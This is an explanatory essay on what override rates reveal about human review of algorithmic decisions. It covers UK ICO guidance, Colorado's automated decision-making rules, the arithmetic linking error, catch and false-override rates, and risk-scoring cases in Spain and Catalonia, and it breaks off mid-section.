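# What Override Rates Show About Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions

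## What an override rate counts and who treats it as evidence

Many organisations let software make the first judgement on a case and leave the final decision to an employee. For example, a bank's model suggests approving or declining a loan, a hospital's prescribing system warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly, and a recruitment tool ranks job applicants. The override rate is the share of these suggestions that employees reject or change. Regulators, agencies and companies look at it because it is easy to compute and seems relevant to whether the people who are supposed to check the software actually do so.

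Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and a recruitment tool marks 80 of them green, 120 amber and 200 red. The company normally interviews the green applicants and rejects the red ones, while a hiring manager decides about the amber ones without guidance. A green or red mark is a recommendation, meaning an output for one case that comes with a default action. If the manager, who is the reviewer, rejects a green applicant or interviews a red one, and the system records it, she has made an override. She cannot override an amber mark, because it has no default action. The override rate, O, is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewed, and one minus O is the agreement rate, which some fields call the concurrence rate.

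Agreement means only that the human decision matches the recommendation. A manager who reads the answers of an applicant the tool marked red, checks the CV and concludes that the person cannot do the job has agreed with the tool. So has a manager who sees the red mark and clicks "reject" without any assessment. The two rejections look identical in the company's records, but the second is deference, which means agreeing because of the output alone. People call deference rubber-stamping when it becomes routine.

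Automation bias is one cause of deference. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses the term for when people routinely rely on a system's output and stop using their own judgement or questioning whether the output might be wrong. It says people tend to see AI models as objective because they are based on mathematics and data, and trust them regardless of their accuracy. A manager may also defer because she has one afternoon to review 400 files, or because she expects trouble from her employer if she departs from the tool. The second reason is presumably why the ICO wants reviewers to be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override.

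### How counting choices change the rate

Suppose the manager reads the 80 green files carefully and turns down 16 of those applicants, then glances at the red list and rejects all 200. The override rate for these same decisions depends on what the company divides by.

| What the company counts | Overrides | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16 | 400 | 4% |
| All recommendations | 16 | 280 | 5.7% |
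| Green recommendations, which she read | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| Red recommendations, which she glanced at | 0 | 200 | 0% |

The definition of O refers to recommendations *reviewed*, so the rate depends on what counts as a review. It is 5.7% if a glance counts and 20% if it does not, because the second figure leaves out the 200 people she never considered.

The direction of the overrides also matters. All 16 went against the applicant. The company could truthfully report that its manager overrides one in five of the recommendations she reads, even though her review has helped no applicant. Because the rate combines harsher and more lenient overrides, two offices with the same rate can be overriding in opposite directions.

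The choice of denominator matters more for alert systems. A payment-monitoring program might check 10,000 payments and raise 200 alerts, of which an investigator dismisses 180. She has overridden 90% of the alerts, or 1.8% of the payments. If she finds out some other way that one of the other 9,800 payments is fraudulent, her discovery appears in neither figure unless the bank treats the absence of an alert as a recommendation to let a payment through.

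Dismissing an alert is also different from rejecting its recommendation. A doctor may close a warning about two interacting drugs and prescribe both, but lower one of the doses because of the warning. A log of dismissals counts this as an override, even though the warning changed the treatment. To detect that change, someone would need to know what the doctor would have prescribed without the warning.

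The override rate also depends on how partial changes are counted. Suppose the hiring manager gives ten more green applicants a short phone call instead of an interview. The company can count these as agreements, because the applicants stayed in the process, or as overrides, because they didn't get the interview that a green mark brings. The override rate among green applicants is 20% under the first convention and 32.5% under the second. With a numerical recommendation, such as a credit limit, somebody has to decide how far the reviewer must move the number before the change counts as an override.

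Some employers let a reviewer depart from the software only with a supervisor's approval. Another manager, working under this rule, might think that 12 of the 200 red applicants deserve an interview. Each request requires a form and a conversation, so she requests only five, and her supervisor approves three. The override rate among red applicants is 6% if it counts her own judgements, 2.5% if it counts her requests and 1.5% if it counts the final decisions. The other nine cases are recorded as agreement with the software.

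Other disagreements are never recorded. A reviewer who thinks a score is wrong may change the applicant's years of experience until the tool gives a passing score, or bring the candidate in through a referral, and the record will show that she agreed with the tool. An organisation that makes overrides laborious should expect more of this, and therefore a lower recorded override rate, even if its reviewers disagree with the software as often as before.

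### The ICO's warning about routine agreement

UK data protection law provides safeguards when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view, contest the decision and get an explanation of its logic. These duties do not apply to an organisation that uses software only to support a human decision, provided that the human input is meaningful. Such an organisation therefore has a practical reason to show that its reviewers contribute meaningfully.

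The ICO advises organisations to analyse how many times, and why, reviewers accept or reject a system's outputs. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs "and cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed them", their decisions may in effect count as solely automated. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, described the same warning in an earlier ICO post, written while the regulator was still developing its proposed framework for auditing AI.

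The warning applies only when reviewers routinely agree with the tool and cannot show that they assessed each case, so routine agreement alone does not make a decision automated. The ICO puts no figure on "routinely". An employer whose managers agree with the tool 99% of the time could be in a sound position if it can show that they assessed each case, while one with 90% agreement and no such evidence could be in trouble. On this reading, a low override rate is a reason to investigate, but the outcome depends on whether reviewers weighed the recommendation, considered the available data and took other factors into account. The ICO adds that a review is arguably not meaningful enough if reviewers see only the data that the system used. This is a demanding standard, because a manager could read everything on her screen and still fall short if she never met the applicant or saw anything new.

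The Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, has since put the idea into statute. It added an Article 22A to the UK's data protection regulation, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, reports that most employers the regulator asked believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants at all.

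The ICO gives the example of a manager whose tool sorts candidates into red, amber and green. Her training tells her to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. One hiring round can thus include meaningful review for some candidates and none for others. An override rate for the whole round averages over that difference, so the 20% in the table above would make the manager look like an active reviewer even though she barely looked at the candidates who most needed her attention.

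*Human review*, a section of the ICO's audit toolkit, asks organisations to log each override by a human reviewer, with the reasons. The log is useful for learning where the software goes wrong. It is much less useful for investigating the cases the ICO warns about, where the reviewer agreed with the software, because it has no entries for them. An almost empty log could come from a diligent reviewer with an excellent tool or from a reviewer who never opens a file.

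The toolkit contains better tools for that purpose. The ICO also wants a record of the considerations behind human review decisions and a manageable caseload for each reviewer, and it suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. Because the organisation knows the right answer to a planted case, it can tell whether the reviewer noticed the misleading information, which it cannot learn from the override rate on ordinary cases.

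The ICO does not regard overrides as good in themselves either. In its toolkit, it covers the risk that reviewers introduce errors that the system would not have made, and asks for a way to overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". In its main guidance, it notes that a human at the end of an automated process may reintroduce human biases. If an organisation regularly changes decisions after the people affected complain, the ICO wants it to consider how to amend the system, and to suspend the system if necessary when the mistakes are grave or frequent. Frequent human corrections are here a sign of bad software, and are little evidence of how good the reviewers are.

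### Colorado and the match between output and decision

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with an Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The Act applies to software that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, for example in hiring or lending. A company that uses such software must tell people about it, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days and, to the extent commercially reasonable, offer a human review. To count as material influence, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. Nobody can directly observe whether the output affected the outcome, because that depends on what the decision-maker would have done without it.

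The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two alternative standards with the same trigger. Under both, the state would presume that the output influenced the decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen the data, and it was consistent with the outcome. An override would therefore have kept a case outside the presumption.

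The alternatives set different tests for a company that wanted to rebut the presumption. Under one, it could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, had never viewed it, or had applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Under the other, it was expected to show an independent review of substantial other information, an outcome consistent with that information, and a decision-maker with the authority and knowledge to decide on it. Recording a judgement first is the only item on either list designed to separate agreement from deference, since a manager who writes "reject" before the red mark appears cannot have rejected the applicant because of it.

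The match condition remained in the interim draft of 6 October, according to the National Law Review, and speakers disputed it at the public hearing on 26 October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) records a split over cases in which the output and an independent human review lead to the same result. Some speakers wanted a test of reliance on the software, while others supported the presumption. Speakers also asked whether a human review requested by a consumer counts as meaningful based on its independence and quality or on whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Anyone who treats a low override rate as proof of empty review is judging the review by whether it changes the outcome.

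The department adopted its rules on 19 November, and they appear to have dropped the match condition. Staney's newsletter for recruiters, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), quotes the adopted Rule 6.2 as applying to a score or ranking "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", the deployer being the employer. In Staney's account, the presumption begins when the recruiter sees the score. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), also has no match condition. Under that summary, an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if someone uses it to filter or organise the information, or if it decides the case without meaningful human involvement. Both accounts are second-hand, and Staney quotes only fragments of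 the rule, so the adopted text could still contain a matching requirement.

If they are right, disagreement with the output no longer keeps a decision outside the presumption, but it can still help an employer rebut it. Staney reports that the evidence an employer can use includes a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output", as well as proof that the decision-maker had enough time, authority and expertise. He also relays an example from Rule 6.3, in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, and she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list, even if she would have chosen the same candidate after a review.

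Keeping disagreement on the list is harder to defend. A manager who rejects a highly ranked applicant because she dislikes his accent has departed from the output without assessing anything that matters to the job. Employers who want their tools to stay outside the law would also have some reason to override a few outputs just to create a record of disagreement. For now the stakes are limited, because the presumption decides only whether the Act covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a court order also bars the state's Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a ruling on a motion by the AI company xAI, which is challenging the Act.

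The ICO and Colorado both worry that reviewers agree too easily. Hospitals and bank supervisors worry about the opposite. Doctors may close most of the medication warnings they see, and bank supervisors watch for lending staff who depart too often from credit scores. The same override rate might trouble a hospital pharmacist and reassure a data protection auditor, but the rate alone doesn't justify either reaction. For example, two hiring managers can each agree with 95 recommendations out of 100, one because she read every file and found five mistakes, the other because she read none and turned down five applicants on a whim.

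## How the rate depends on the algorithm's errors and the reviewers' skill

An override rate depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and how well reviewers can tell when it is. For decisions with two possible answers, such as interviewing an applicant or rejecting her, arithmetic connects the rate to three other quantities and shows how a careful hiring manager and a careless one can have the same rate.

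The correctable error rate, e, is the share of recommendations that a competent reviewer could have recognized as mistaken from the information available at the time. Here, "wrong" refers only to those recommendations, and "right" refers to all others. The catch rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that they override. In signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish signals from noise, h and f are the hit rate and the false alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies that theory to people who have to notice an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

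Wrong recommendations make up a share e of all cases, and reviewers override a share h of them, which adds e·h to the override rate. Right recommendations make up the remaining 1 − e, and reviewers override a share f of those, which adds (1 − e)·f. Every override belongs to one of these groups, so:

O = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The wrong decisions after review are the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted, e·(1 − h), plus the right ones they overrode, (1 − e)·f.

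Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers override 100 of the 1,000. Both e and O are then 10%. The table shows three ways the reviewers could have chosen those 100 overrides.

| Review | h | f | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Random | 10% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 180 (18%) |
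| Worst possible | 0% | 11.1% | 0 | 100 | 200 (20%) |

Without review, 100 decisions would have been wrong. Reviewers who override at random correct ten of them and add 90 new errors. The worst case is unlikely, but a reviewer with a strong prejudice against a group of people whom the tool assesses correctly could come close to it. The spread is even wider for a less accurate algorithm. In an example from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm gets seven out of ten recommendations right and reviewers override three, so between 40% and 100% of the final decisions can be correct.

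### What a known error rate adds

The override rate is more informative if an organisation also knows e. Because e·h is one part of O, h is at most O/e. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1% of all recommendations, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. If reviewers override more recommendations than are wrong, the excess must fall on right ones, so f is at least (O − e)/(1 − e).

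The final error rate also has limits. Let c be the share of all cases in which an override corrects a wrong recommendation. The other overrides, O − c, spoil right recommendations. Review therefore removes c from the algorithm's error rate and adds O − c:

Final error = e − c + (O − c) = e + O − 2c

The final error is at least |e − O| and at most the smaller of e + O and 2 − e − O. It is lowest when c is as large as possible. The largest possible c is the smaller of e and O, because reviewers cannot correct more errors than the algorithm makes, or more than the number of recommendations they override. The final error is highest when c is as small as possible. This is usually zero, because there are enough right recommendations for every override to be of a right one, and the final error is then e + O. If O is larger than 1 − e, reviewers must override some wrong recommendations, and the upper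 limit falls to 2 − e − O. The table shows these limits for an algorithm with e = 10%.

| Override rate | Highest possible catch rate | Lowest possible final error | Highest possible final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 20% | 40% |

The final error rate differs from the algorithm's own error rate by at most the override rate, O. Reviewers who override 1% of recommendations can't improve or worsen the error rate by more than one percentage point, however careful or careless they are.

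If the override rate is more than twice e, the review must have made decisions worse. In the example, reviewers who override 30% of recommendations must have spoiled at least 20% of cases and can have corrected at most 10%. Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same threshold in terms of recommendations followed. They conclude that if an algorithm is right 90% of the time, reviewers who follow fewer than 80% of its recommendations can never do better than the algorithm alone. If the algorithm is right more than half the time, no override rate guarantees that the review improved decisions, because any overrides could have raised the final error rate above e.

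These limits are much less useful if e is uncertain. With an override rate of 10% and an error rate between 5% and 15%, the final error could be anywhere from 0% to 25%, and the catch rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### When overriding beats the algorithm alone

Override precision, p, is the share of overrides that replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision. The share of cases that reviewers correct, c, equals p·O, which turns the formula for the final error into:

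Final error = e + O·(1 − 2p)

Review reduces errors only if the precision of overrides, p, exceeds one half, because each good override removes one error and each bad override adds one. In the example with 1,000 cases, precision is 100% for perfect review, 10% for random overriding and 0% in the worst case. Random overriding has an expected precision equal to the algorithm's error rate, e, so it makes decisions worse on average if the algorithm is right more than half of the time.

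Schoeffer and colleagues reconstructed these quantities from earlier experiments. In one, the AI was right in about 67% of cases. Participants who saw non-interactive explanations overrode 14.1% of its predictions, including 4.1% that were wrong and 10.0% that were right. Their precision was 29%, and their final accuracy fell to 61.5%. In another experiment, the AI was right in only 57% of cases. Participants without explanations overrode 40.4% of its predictions with a precision of 53%, which raised accuracy by about two points, to 59.5%. Someone who knew only the override rates might have worried about the second group, although it improved on the AI's accuracy and the first group did not.

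Precision can exceed one half by luck when there are few overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if reviewers override three of ten recommendations at random, and three of the ten are wrong, they have an 18.3% chance of beating the algorithm. If they override five of 100 recommendations at random, and the algorithm is right 60% of the time, the chance is about 31%. So a small office learns little about its reviewers from an audit that finds three of its last five overrides were justified.

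The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let M be the cost of a missed error, meaning a wrong recommendation that the reviewer accepts, and W the cost of a wrong override. Each good override saves M and each bad one costs W, so the net benefit of review per case is:

O·[p·M − (1 − p)·W]

Overriding does more good than harm when p, the share of overrides that are justified, is greater than W/(M + W), where M is the harm of following a wrong recommendation and W is the harm of overriding a correct one. Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that recommends stopping or continuing people's payments, and regards wrongly stopping a payment as nine times as bad as wrongly continuing one. For recommendations to stop, M is nine and W is one, so overriding does more good than harm if more than one in ten overrides is justified. If more than a tenth of these recommendations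 are wrong, even overriding at random meets this condition. The office would then do better still by continuing every payment that the tool recommends stopping, which means the tool recommends stopping too readily given how the office weighs the two errors.

For recommendations to continue a payment, the costs swap places and the threshold is nine in ten. The office therefore needs to measure precision separately for each direction, because an average of 50% could combine overrides that are well worth making with others that do serious harm. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) gives thresholds of the same form for the reverse case, where an algorithm advises against a person's decision. In the simplest version, the algorithm should do so when the probability that the person is mistaken reaches one cost divided by the sum of both. Which cost is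 the numerator depends on whether the person decided yes or no.

### How one number can hide false alarms

Reporting reviewers' accuracy instead would not avoid these problems, because accuracy also combines h and f into one number. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this using language models rather than people as reviewers. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each request had several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the recommended restaurant either met all of them or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, one of the customer reviews shown always revealed it. The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked, from no explanation to a detailed account of every criterion.

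The models rejected between 99% and 100% of the wrong recommendations whichever account they saw. But when the customer reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant's name, the models rejected 60% of the right recommendations with the detailed account, up from 39% with no account. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models had become more willing to reject recommendations. They spotted errors as well as before, which a reader could easily miss from the accuracy figures alone.

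An override rate would have been even more misleading if read as a measure of diligence. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the share of cases the models rejected rose from about 69% to 80%, but 105 of the roughly 112 extra rejections per 1,000 cases were of correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a missed error and a false alarm each count as one unit of harm, the total per 1,000 cases rises from 202 to 300 units. The detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

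About 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct recommendations were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint, but false alarms still increased with the amount of detail in three of the five models. The two Anthropic models changed much less than the others.

It's unclear how far these results apply to human reviewers, because the study had no human participants and the evidence needed to spot each error was always on the screen. Half the recommendations were wrong, which makes the rejections look more precise than they would be for a tool that is rarely wrong. The arithmetic applies to people too, though, and there is a reasonable case for looking at several figures together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a hospital example in which senior clinicians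 examine clusters of overrides alongside patterns of false positives and false negatives.

### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

All of these formulas depend on what counts as a wrong recommendation. A sound recommendation can have a bad outcome, so approving a loan that the borrower later fails to repay is not necessarily an error. If a bank's model correctly estimates that each of 1,000 applicants has a 5% risk of default, and the bank accepts that level of risk, it should approve all of them and expect about 50 to default. Some will lose their jobs or fall ill a year later, and nobody could have known which ones when the loans were approved.

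Suppose that ten of the 50 borrowers who defaulted had submitted forged payslips that a careful reviewer could have recognised, and that a loan officer rejected exactly those ten. The correctable error rate and her override rate are both 1%, and her catch rate is 100%. If the bank used defaults to measure errors instead, it would put e at 5% and conclude that she had missed 40 of 50 errors. It might then press her to override more, which she could do only by rejecting sound applications.

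Good outcomes can also be misleading. An applicant with forged payslips may repay the whole loan, but a reviewer would still have been right to override the approval.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between two ways of judging whether people rely on AI appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts recommendations that turn out to be correct and rejects the others. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person defers to the AI when its expected performance is better than their own. Fok and Weld consider the outcome-graded definition problematic because the same choice can count as appropriate or inappropriate depending on what happens later. The correctable error rate is closer to the strategy-graded definition, since both depend on what a person could reasonably have expected at the time.

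The correctable error rate also depends on what reviewers can find out. A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs has few ways to discover that a payslip is forged. If the bank lets her phone the employer, more of the model's errors become correctable and e rises, although the model is no worse. This is another reason for the ICO's view that reviewers should see more than the data the system used. A vendor's published accuracy figure is a poor substitute for e because it reflects errors that no reviewer could have caught and may come from a different population.

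### Decisions with more than two options

When a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one, but when there are more options, the replacement can also be wrong. Suppose a hospital's software assigns one of several hundred billing codes to each of 1,000 patient records and gets 100 wrong. A clerk overrides 100 codes. She replaces 40 wrong codes with the right one, 25 right codes with a wrong one, and 35 wrong codes with another wrong one. Her work reduces the number of errors from 100 to 85, even though only 40% of her overrides produced the right code.

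Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give the general formula. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. The gain in accuracy is the override rate multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that are rescues and the share that are regressions. In terms of the final error, with q for the share of overrides that are regressions:

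Final error = e + O·(q − p)

For yes/no decisions, q is 1 − p, which gives the earlier formula. With more options, precision only needs to exceed q. The identity for the override rate still holds, but h then measures how many wrong recommendations reviewers rejected, which may be many more than they corrected. The clerk, for example, rejected 75 of the 100 wrong codes but corrected 40. The lowest possible final error is still |e − O|, but the highest becomes e + O, capped at 100%, because overriding a wrong recommendation no longer guarantees a correction.

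Ma and Zhang studied AI models that answer competition mathematics questions. Each model gave 16 responses, and the researchers replaced the most common answer if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the attempts were computer programs written by the model, requiring five to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 correct ones per 100 cases. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. Accuracy gains were similar, at 2.15 and 2.59 percentage points.

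Stricter rules always made overrides rarer, but they did not consistently make them better. When a more accurate model supplied the further attempts, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% when seven had to agree to 54% when all eight did. The 54% figure comes from only five different questions, so it is weak evidence that unanimity is a worse rule. It does show that a lower override rate need not mean better-chosen overrides.

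Overrides are even harder to judge when the recommendation is a number. If the right credit limit is £5,000 and a loan officer changes the recommended £9,000 to £6,000, the new limit is still wrong, but most people would call it an improvement. A count of rescues and regressions would leave this out, so the bank would have to measure how far each limit was from the right one.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

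A reviewer can follow an algorithm too often, too rarely, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems. It defines her reliance level as the share of cases in which she follows the recommendation, counting only those where her own judgement differed from it before she saw it. It excludes cases where she already agreed because she would have made the same decision without the algorithm.

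If a reviewer never overrides a recommendation she agreed with, her override rate is the share of cases in which she initially disagreed, multiplied by one minus her reliance level (the share of those disagreements in which she gives way). A 5% override rate could come from a reviewer who disagrees in 5% of cases and never gives way, or from one who disagrees in half of all cases and gives way in 90% of them.

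Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each assess the same 1,000 applications and make the same initial judgements. They disagree with the tool in 200 cases. The tool is right in 120 of these, and they are right in 80. In the 800 cases where they agree with the tool, both are right 780 times. Always following the tool would give 900 correct decisions, and always following their own judgement would give 860. Guo and colleagues call the better of these, 900, the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is the best result anyone could expect from choosing between the tool and the person case by case, using the information available. If that information is enough to settle all 200 disagreements, the benchmark is 980, and reaching it requires exactly 80 overrides.

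Anna overrides 80 recommendations, which is the ideal number, but only 50 of her overrides are right, and she ends up with 920 correct decisions. Ben overrides only 40, half the ideal number, but all of his overrides are right, and he ends up with 940 correct decisions.

Guo and colleagues would divide these shortfalls into two kinds of loss. They calculate the best result a person could achieve with the reviewer's level of reliance, which is 980 for Anna and 940 for Ben. The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and this figure, and the discrimination loss is the gap between this figure and the reviewer's actual result. They express both as a share of the possible gain over the baseline, here 80 decisions. Anna has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 75%, while Ben has a reliance loss of 50% and no discrimination loss. Telling Ben to override more could help, but Anna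 needs to get better at recognising when the tool is wrong.

Their approach also resolves a puzzle in earlier experiments. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, it seems she should have followed the advice more. Yet researchers often found that most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she should have followed it less. Both patterns can occur together. If e is 30%, h is 10% and f is 5%, the reviewer corrects 3% of cases and spoils 3.5%, so she does slightly worse than the algorithm. But 27 of the 30.5 percentage points of final error are wrong recommendations that she accepted. Changing how often she overrides would help her little, because she can barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

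Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better than either people or the AI alone. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Most of their shortfall from ideal performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so training them to be more sceptical in general would have helped little. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would have added almost nothing, so an override rate close to zero would have been about right.

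The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because, when every case is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that an ideal decision-maker could work out the correct answer to each case. This counts some unforeseeable errors as avoidable, so it probably overstates the loss. They report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious calculation that groups similar cases together.

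Researchers also disagree about whether following a good algorithm every time is appropriate. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, it is appropriate if the algorithm has the better expected result in every disagreement with the reviewer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, argues instead that users who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well but are merely complying. An employer that cares only about correct decisions could be content with such a reviewer, but a regulator that requires a genuine assessment of each person could not.

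To measure reliance this way, an organisation needs to know what its reviewers thought before they saw the recommendation, which an ordinary override log doesn't record. It could ask them to write down a judgement first, which one of Colorado's proposed tests would have rewarded. This takes time, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may also anchor on their first guess and stick to it after seeing the recommendation. Measuring reliance could therefore change the override rate.

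## What a low override rate shows

A regulator who finds a very low override rate will often suspect that the reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to continue or stop each person's payments. An auditor rechecks a sample of old files and finds that 10% of the recommendations contained errors a competent caseworker could have seen, yet the office's caseworkers override only 1%. The case against them runs like this:

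1. The algorithm makes correctable errors at a known rate.
2. Reviewers have the information, time and authority to see those errors.
3. Reviewers who see an error override the recommendation.
4. The office records every override.
5. The recorded override rate is far below the error rate.
6. So the reviewers are deferring to the algorithm.

The arithmetic in the previous section supports part of this, because caseworkers who override 1% of recommendations can have caught at most a tenth of the errors. It doesn't show why they missed the rest. Deference is one possible reason, but the auditor has to rule out the others before concluding that it was the cause.

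### Other explanations for a low rate

The 1% override rate looks bad only because the auditor found errors in 10% of the files. If the auditor had found errors in 1%, the caseworkers could have caught all of them. An organisation that has never rechecked a sample of its decisions has nothing to compare its override rate with. Anyone who treats 95% agreement as evidence of poor oversight without such a check is assuming that the algorithm is wrong in more than 5% of cases.

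A caseworker may also see only what the software saw. If both rely on a database that lists the wrong income, she will agree with the software however carefully she reads the file. She isn't deferring, but her review doesn't help the person whose payment has stopped. A caseworker with two minutes per file, by contrast, probably does defer, so the conclusion is true even though the premise that she had enough time is false. The fault then lies mainly with whoever set her workload.

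Some reviewers see an error and let it stand because overriding the algorithm means filling in a long form or arguing with a supervisor. The legal researcher Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials disregard their own judgement partly because of automation bias and partly because of defensive habits in the civil service. Automation bias stops an official from noticing a mistake, while defensiveness stops her from acting on one she has noticed. Both produce the same override rate, but training officials to be more sceptical would help only with automation bias.

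Staff can also disagree without recording an override, as when a caseworker edits the income field until the software gives the answer she wants. An office can look for this by counting how often staff rerun a case with changed inputs.

Finally, a caseworker may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. This should happen when the recommendation is right, but it can also happen when it is wrong, because people and software often find the same cases hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for this in software security, where one AI model may write code and another may check it. The chance that the first makes an error and the second misses it equals the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates across cases, which is positive when both models tend to do badly on the same cases.

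Suppose half of the benefits files are easy and half are hard. The software is wrong in 2% of the easy files and 18% of the hard ones, and a caseworker working alone would miss 10% of errors in easy files and 90% in hard ones. Even if she never defers to the software, she catches only 18% of its errors and misses an error in 8.2% of files. Multiplying the software's average error rate (10%) by her average miss rate across the two kinds of file (50%) gives 5%, which is too low because most of the errors are in the hard files, where she misses the most.

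### Risk scores for violent partners in Spain

Spain's interior ministry runs VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man reported for violence against a woman will attack her again. Police officers mark 35 indicators as present or absent, and the software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers leave the level unchanged in 95% of cases. It concludes that they are leaving the decision to the system.

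The finding that officers left 95% of scores unchanged comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. It describes an older tool, because the developers later validated a new version of the questionnaire on cases from late 2015, and another version followed in 2019. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of *officers* chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. A 5% override rate could come from every officer raising one score in 20, or from a few officers making all the changes while most never use their discretion.

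Outsiders don't know how often the scores are wrong. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which never took place. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) says the government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) describes the published research as relatively positive but notes criticism that the researchers work on the tool with the government. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says the system performs reasonably well but may have systematically underestimated risk, and that some officers follow it blindly.

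Even a full list of the software's errors would have to be split by direction, because an officer who can only raise scores can't correct the ones that are too high. If 150 of 1,000 scores were too high and 50 were too low, the software would be wrong 20% of the time, but a perfect officer would correct only the 50 and leave 95% of the scores unchanged.

Officers also enter the answers that produce the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present, and would then have no reason to raise the level. Officers may also hesitate to raise it because the higher level could require resources that the force doesn't have. According to Eticas, the developers set the cut-offs between levels partly to match the police resources available for protection.

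Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the automatic score more when the pandemic increased their workload. If the tool and the cases stayed the same, this increase is better evidence of deference than the 95% agreement rate, because an officer who assesses each case should not agree more often just because she is busier. Eticas had no data on how the workload affected women's protection.

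### Risk scores for prisoners in Catalonia

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter risk factors, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 staff members, called validators, then decide whether the rating fits the data. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports changes to the results in less than 5% of cases and calls the human intervention minimal. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official says the algorithm's result matches the validators' in at least 95% of cases.

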